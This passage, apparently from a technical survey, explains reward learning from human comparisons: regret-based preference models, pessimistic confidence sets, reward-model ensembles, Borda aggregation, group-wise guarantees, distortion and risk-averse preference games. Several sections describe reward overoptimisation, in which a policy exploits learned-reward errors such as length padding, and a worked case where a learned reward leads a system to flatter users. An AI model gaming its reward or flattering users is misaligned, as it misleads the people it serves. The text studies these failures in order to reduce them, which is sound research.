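Suppose a robot is five steps from an exit and loses 1 per step. In one clip it takes two steps towards the exit, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people pick each clip half the time. The shortfall is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. With Bradley-Terry noise, Knox and colleagues' model predicts that people pick the first clip 98% of the time.

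An analyst who sees that 98% and assumes people compare total rewards would conclude that stepping towards the exit is rewarding in itself. If the exit later moved, a robot with this learned reward could still walk to its old location.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons based on shortfalls identify a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. Comparisons based on total reward may fail to do so if people never make mistakes, if paths can differ in length or if each clip contains only one step. In a grid world, the shortfall model also predicted real people's choices better and led to better policies. But the shortfall model assumes people recognise optimal behaviour, which they are less likely to do in a field they don't know well.

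The two models agree when both clips start in the same state, run to the end of the task and involve no randomness. Complete answers to the same prompt meet these conditions if each comparison covers the whole task. The choice between the models matters more when people judge part of a conversation or the first few steps of an agent's work.

### Pessimism over a confidence set

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, apply maximin to rewards that the data cannot confidently reject. They assume that an answer's reward is θ · φ, where φ is a list of known features and θ gives their unknown weights. Let θ̂ be the maximum-likelihood estimate, the weights under which the observed choices are most probable. The confidence set Θ contains all weights that satisfy a size limit and

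‖θ − θ̂‖ ≤ f,

where the distance counts a feature heavily if the comparisons often varied it and lightly if they rarely did. The rule is to

choose π to maximise min θ · (φ(π) − v),

where the minimum runs over Θ, φ(π) is the average feature list of the policy's answers and v is a reference list. Ignoring the size limit, the minimum equals

θ̂ · (φ(π) − v) − f · ‖(Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ(π) − v)‖.

The matrix Σ measures how much the compared options differed in each feature, and λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The last term penalizes differences from the reference that the comparisons seldom covered.

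Zhu and colleagues give an example with four answers where the maximum-likelihood estimate fails. Suppose the first feature is flattery, with a true weight of −1, and the second is a worked example, with a true weight of 0.1. People compare the two flattering answers with each other n − 1 times, and compare a flattering answer with the plain one only once. With these weights, the flattering answer has a 27% chance of winning that single comparison. The table shows the result when it wins and n is large.

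| Answer | True reward | Maximum-likelihood estimate | Worst value relative to the plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery and example | −0.9 | 1.5 | −0.9 or lower |
| Flattery only | −1 | 1.4 | −1 or lower |
| Plain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Example only | 0.1 | 0.1 | Just under 0.1 |

The estimated weight on flattery rises to the size limit because a single observation is too little to constrain it. A system that acts on the estimate flatters the user and loses 1 compared with the best answer. Zhu and colleagues prove that its expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1. Pessimism picks the answer with only an example, and its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. That answer appears in no comparison, but the value of an example can be estimated from the many comparisons between flattering answers, provided that an example is worth the same without flattery.

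The result depends on the reference v. Zhu and colleagues introduce it because comparisons reveal only differences between answers. Without it, an answer could get an enormous penalty for a feature that all answers share. Their rule of thumb is to use the most common feature list in the data. Here, that is the list for the flattery-only answer, which appears in every comparison. Relative to that answer, adding an example is almost certainly a small gain, while dropping the flattery could be a large loss, so the pessimistic policy would flatter the user every time. As in the tarmac and mud example, a designer who wants maximin to be cautious has to decide what counts as safe.

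The radius f of a confidence set falls roughly as 1/√n, so with enough comparisons of every kind the set shrinks to a single reward, up to constants, and pessimism stops mattering. A feasible set, by contrast, may not shrink at all. If nobody ever compared a flattering answer with an unflattering one, a million comparisons would settle the value of examples but leave the value of flattery anywhere within the size limit. A pessimistic learner that starts from the plain answer would avoid flattery even if people loved it, and more data of the same kind would never correct this.

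Zhu and colleagues' guarantee multiplies f by a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the difference between the best policy and the reference. If the coverage is good, no method can improve on pessimism's worst-case loss by more than a constant factor. The analysis also gives a reason for the common practice in language-model training of penalising the new policy for moving away from the original model, because people have seldom compared answers that the original model rarely gives.

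### Ensembles of reward models

The confidence set is hard to compute for a neural network, so researchers have trained several reward models on the same comparisons and treated disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. They hoped to prevent overoptimisation, in which continued training keeps raising the learned reward while the true reward rises and then falls.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the true score. They compared three ways to combine the learned models' scores: the average, the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. They tested these with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest combined score, and with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm.

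With best-of-n sampling, averaging the scores of several reward models, taking the lowest score, and penalising disagreement all improved the final gold score by up to about 30% over the average result for single reward models. The improvement reached about 75% when 25% of the labels were noisy. With the noisy labels, averaging still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score and penalising disagreement did not. With PPO, these two methods reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small penalty for moving away from the original model eliminated it.

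Training several large models takes a lot of compute, so *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) tried one network with three separate output layers. It used three because earlier work had found no benefit from four or five models. The learned reward models had 1.3 billion parameters and the gold model had 6.7 billion. Under ordinary PPO, the gold score showed the usual rise and fall, and the shared network largely prevented the fall.

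These small-model experiments are now mainly of historical interest. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues raised a more lasting objection in late 2023. They found that ensembles make reward errors harder to exploit but don't eliminate the problem, because all the members can make similar mistakes. If longer answers happened to win most comparisons, every member may learn to reward length, and the lowest score in the ensemble will still favour padding. Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards did better than those whose members differed only in their final training. An ensemble samples the rewards that one training method tends to find, which may be a small part of the feasible set.

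Taking the lowest score is a form of maximin, so it also requires the models' scores to share a zero point. Subtracting each model's score for the same reference answer would provide one, but the choice of reference would then matter, as it does for Zhu and colleagues.

More recent work also uses ensembles to represent disagreement between people. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the proportions in the data. If 30% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, models with about 30% of the weight should prefer it too. Taking the lowest score over such an ensemble would protect the least satisfied group, which is a different aim from guarding against errors.

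### One unknown reward or several conflicting ones

Policies A and B from the earlier table show the difference. A returns 10 under r1 and 0 under r2, while B returns 0 under r1 and 8 under r2. If r1 and r2 are two guesses about one person's reward, only one is true. The designers might find out which by asking another question, and could then deploy A for r1 or B for r2. If r1 and r2 are the tastes of two groups, both are true. By asking more questions, the designers would learn the size of each group, but the groups would still conflict.

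The weights also have different meanings. A probability of 0.6 for r1 is a belief about one person, whereas a 60% share of the population is a fact one could check with a survey. Averaging the two rewards therefore gives an uncertain forecast for the person but a measure of average welfare for the population.

A system that can identify a user's group can use A for the first group and B for the second, giving them 10 and 8 without a compromise. But Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation may reinforce people's existing views and narrow the information they see. When everybody must share one policy, the designers have to decide how much each group's losses count.

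### What a single reward model does with disagreement

Standard training applies a decision rule implicitly. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell drew attention to "hidden context", anything that affects a person's choice but the learner doesn't see, such as who the person is or which standard they are applying. They showed that fitting one Bradley-Terry reward to data with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda score, the probability that an answer beats a randomly drawn rival.

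The proof is short. If the reward model can give every answer any score, then at the best fit

Borda(y) = average over rivals z of σ(r(y) − r(z)),

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a gap of t. The right-hand side rises with r(y), so a higher Borda score always means a higher reward.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers X, Y, Z from best to worst and 40% rank them Y, Z, X. Then X beats each of the others 60% of the time, and Y always beats Z. Against one of the other two answers chosen at random, X wins 60% of the time, Y wins 70% and Z wins 20%, so the reward model gives Y the highest reward. Without Z, it would give X a higher reward than Y. Adding Z, which nobody ranks first, therefore reverses the order of X and Y, as adding an option can under minimax regret.

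Halpern and colleagues explain that adding near-copies of an answer can change the learned rewards of the answers already present. This can be a serious problem for language models, because they produce many versions of the same answer. One remedy is to give less weight to answers that resemble many others, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

Y is arguably a reasonable choice, since nobody ranks it last. Borda scores favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that divide them, which may suit a general assistant but can also produce bland writing. If developers replace each pair's results with the majority's choice before training, they get a different rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats by majority. In this example that rule picks X, so a step that looks like data cleaning changes whose preference prevails.

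Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed learning a distribution of scores for each answer. A wide distribution is a sign to the developer that something hidden is affecting people's choices, and a cautious system can then judge the answer by the lower end of the distribution instead of the average.

### Guarantees for each group

In 2024 two teams applied worst-case rules to groups of annotators. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues argued that standard training may follow the majority and ignore a minority. Their method, MaxMin-RLHF, sorts annotators into groups by their choices, learns a reward for each group and maximises the lowest expected reward of any group. Keertana Chidambaram and colleagues also infer hidden groups, but minimise the largest regret of any group.

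The two rules can differ sharply if one group is hard to please.

| Answer style | Reward for group 1 | Reward for group 2 | Lowest reward | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 9 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Brief | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6 |

Maximin chooses brief answers, which give group 1 six units less reward than detailed answers and group 2 half a unit more. Minimax regret chooses detailed answers. Comparisons do not determine the level of either group's reward, so one cannot use them to defend maximin on the ground that group 2 is worse off and deserves priority. If 10 were added to both of group 2's rewards, they would fit its choices equally well, but maximin would then choose detailed answers.

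Minimax regret avoids this problem but still depends on the units. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a group that chooses more consistently appears to have stronger preferences. Careful annotators could therefore get more influence than hurried annotators who care just as much.

Both methods also need enough data from each person. Halpern and colleagues point out that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two answers looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposing preferences, because people choose each answer half the time in both cases. A rule that protects the worst-off group should distinguish these cases, since an answer that everyone finds acceptable is very different from one that half the people hate.

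Asking each person for a second comparison can help distinguish indifference from disagreement. Suppose each person judges the same trade-off twice, with independent noise. Each person's two choices will agree about half the time if everyone is indifferent, but almost always if people have strong opposing preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions on how rewards depend on known features, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of preferences. A developer with a fixed budget may therefore benefit from asking fewer people more questions, though a smaller sample could miss small groups.

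### Distortion

Even average welfare can be impossible to determine from comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much a system might lose as a result. Each person has a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and picks x over y with probability

σ(η · (u(x) − u(y))),

where a larger η means more consistent choices. For a given method of choosing a policy, distortion is the largest possible value of

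highest achievable average utility / average utility of the chosen policy

over all populations consistent with the comparisons, for whichever comparisons are worst. A distortion of 2 means that the policy always achieves at least half the best possible average.

Suppose η is 4.6, so a person picks a worthless answer over a perfect one 1% of the time. Suppose also that about 19% of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 81% value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.1. The minority almost always picks the special answer, and the majority picks it 39% of the time because its preference for the others is weak. Overall, the special answer wins exactly half its comparisons, and the other answers also tie with each other.

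Every comparison is therefore a coin toss, and with one comparison per person no method can tell which answer is special. Its average utility is 0.19, compared with 0.08 for each of the others. If there are many answers, any method is likely to miss the special one and achieve less than half the possible average. By making the majority's preference weaker still and adjusting the group sizes, Gölz and colleagues show that no method can guarantee a distortion below

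(η/2) · (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

which is about 2.34 when η is 4.6.

Nash learning from human feedback achieves this limit. Two players each choose a policy, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer its policy's answer to the other's. The method returns an equilibrium policy, which wins at least half the time on average against every permitted rival. When preferences form a cycle, this policy may randomize among several answers instead of arbitrarily favoring one.

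The proof replaces the curved function σ with a straight-line bound. If U is average utility and ℓ = (σ(η) − ½)/η, the probability that people prefer policy π to policy ρ is at most

½ + η · (¼ · U(π) − ℓ · U(ρ)).

Let π be the equilibrium policy and ρ the policy with the highest average utility. Since π wins at least half the time, ¼ · U(π) is at least ℓ · U(ρ). The ratio U(ρ)/U(π) is therefore at most 1/(4ℓ), which equals the limit above.

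| Method | No limit on changes to the original model | Changes limited |
|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | About η/2 | About η/2 |
| Standard reward learning | At least about η, at most of order η² | Can grow exponentially with η |

The figures apply when η is large. Direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same distortion as standard reward learning in this analysis.

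A case with three answers shows why standard training can do so badly when the trained model has to stay close to the original. Let η again be 4.6. A 96% majority values answer c at 1, a at 0.22 and b at 0. The other 4% value b at 1 and both a and c at 0. Almost all comparisons involve c, which easily beats the other two. But b beats c 4.9% of the time and a beats c 4.6% of the time, because the minority supports b so strongly. The reward model therefore ranks b above a.

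This matters only when the system cannot give answer c. Suppose the original model almost never gives c, so the limit on changes leaves a choice between a and b. Standard training chooses b, with an average utility of 0.04, although a would achieve 0.21. Nash learning chooses a because it uses the direct comparisons between a and b, and a wins 70% of them. In a similar example at η = 10, the ratio is about 500 for standard training, compared with a guarantee of 5 for Nash learning.

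These worst cases do not show how often standard training loses much welfare in practice. The exponential example also requires a mismatch between the answers people compare and those the original model gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether standard training does better when the two match. If people compare certain pairs unusually often, the distortion of standard training can have no upper limit. The equilibrium's advantage depends on enough direct comparisons, since a noisy estimate for a rarely compared pair could skew its result too.

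Distortion resembles minimax regret, but it divides by the achieved utility instead of subtracting it. Doubling every utility leaves the ratio unchanged, but adding a constant changes it, so a distortion bound is only as meaningful as the utility scale's zero point. In the example with the special answer, adding 0.5 to every utility would lower the ratio from 2.3 to about 1.2 without changing anyone's choices.

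A result can also be unfair despite a high average utility. The special answer has the highest average utility, but 81% of people get nothing from it. Gölz and colleagues accept that high average utility is necessary but not sufficient when people disagree.

### Preference games that account for risk

Nash learning averages a policy's win rate over the rival answers it might face. Suppose one answer beats every rival 60% of the time, and another beats two thirds of its rivals 90% of the time but always loses to the rest. Both win 60% of the time on average, so Nash learning rates them equally against those rivals.

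Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, replace the average with a risk measure, such as conditional value at risk. If the measure averages over the worst third of rivals, the first answer still scores 60% and the second scores 0. With a penalty for moving away from the original policy π₀, the equilibrium satisfies

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(s(y)/κ),

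where s(y) is the risk-adjusted win rate of answer y against the equilibrium policy itself and κ is the weight of the penalty. Using the ordinary average for s(y) gives Nash learning again.

In the original game, a single language model can train against itself because the two players' chances of winning add up to 1. When the players are risk-averse, the values they place on the game may not add up to 1. For example, if each player has an even chance of winning and judges the game by the worst half of outcomes, both value it at 0. Horwitz and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of risk measures, both players still face the same adjusted problem. The equilibrium is unique and symmetric, so training one model against itself still works. Small samples give biased estimates of risk, so the researchers add a correction that tracks this bias during training.

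They report that risk-adjusted policies had better safety results across different opponents and kinds of harm, with no statistically significant fall in how often people's preferences favoured them. This is encouraging, but a cautious policy should sometimes give up average performance, and a test may be too small to detect the loss.

Designers also have to choose which risk to reduce. The method can apply a risk measure to prompts, pairs of sampled answers, rival answers or groups of annotators, and the main theory concentrates on rivals. Suppose an answer beats every rival 60% of the time because the same 60% of people always prefer it and the other 40% never do. The answer looks safe under a risk measure over rivals, since its win rate is the same against each of them, but it scores 0 under a measure over the two groups that counts only the worse-off group.
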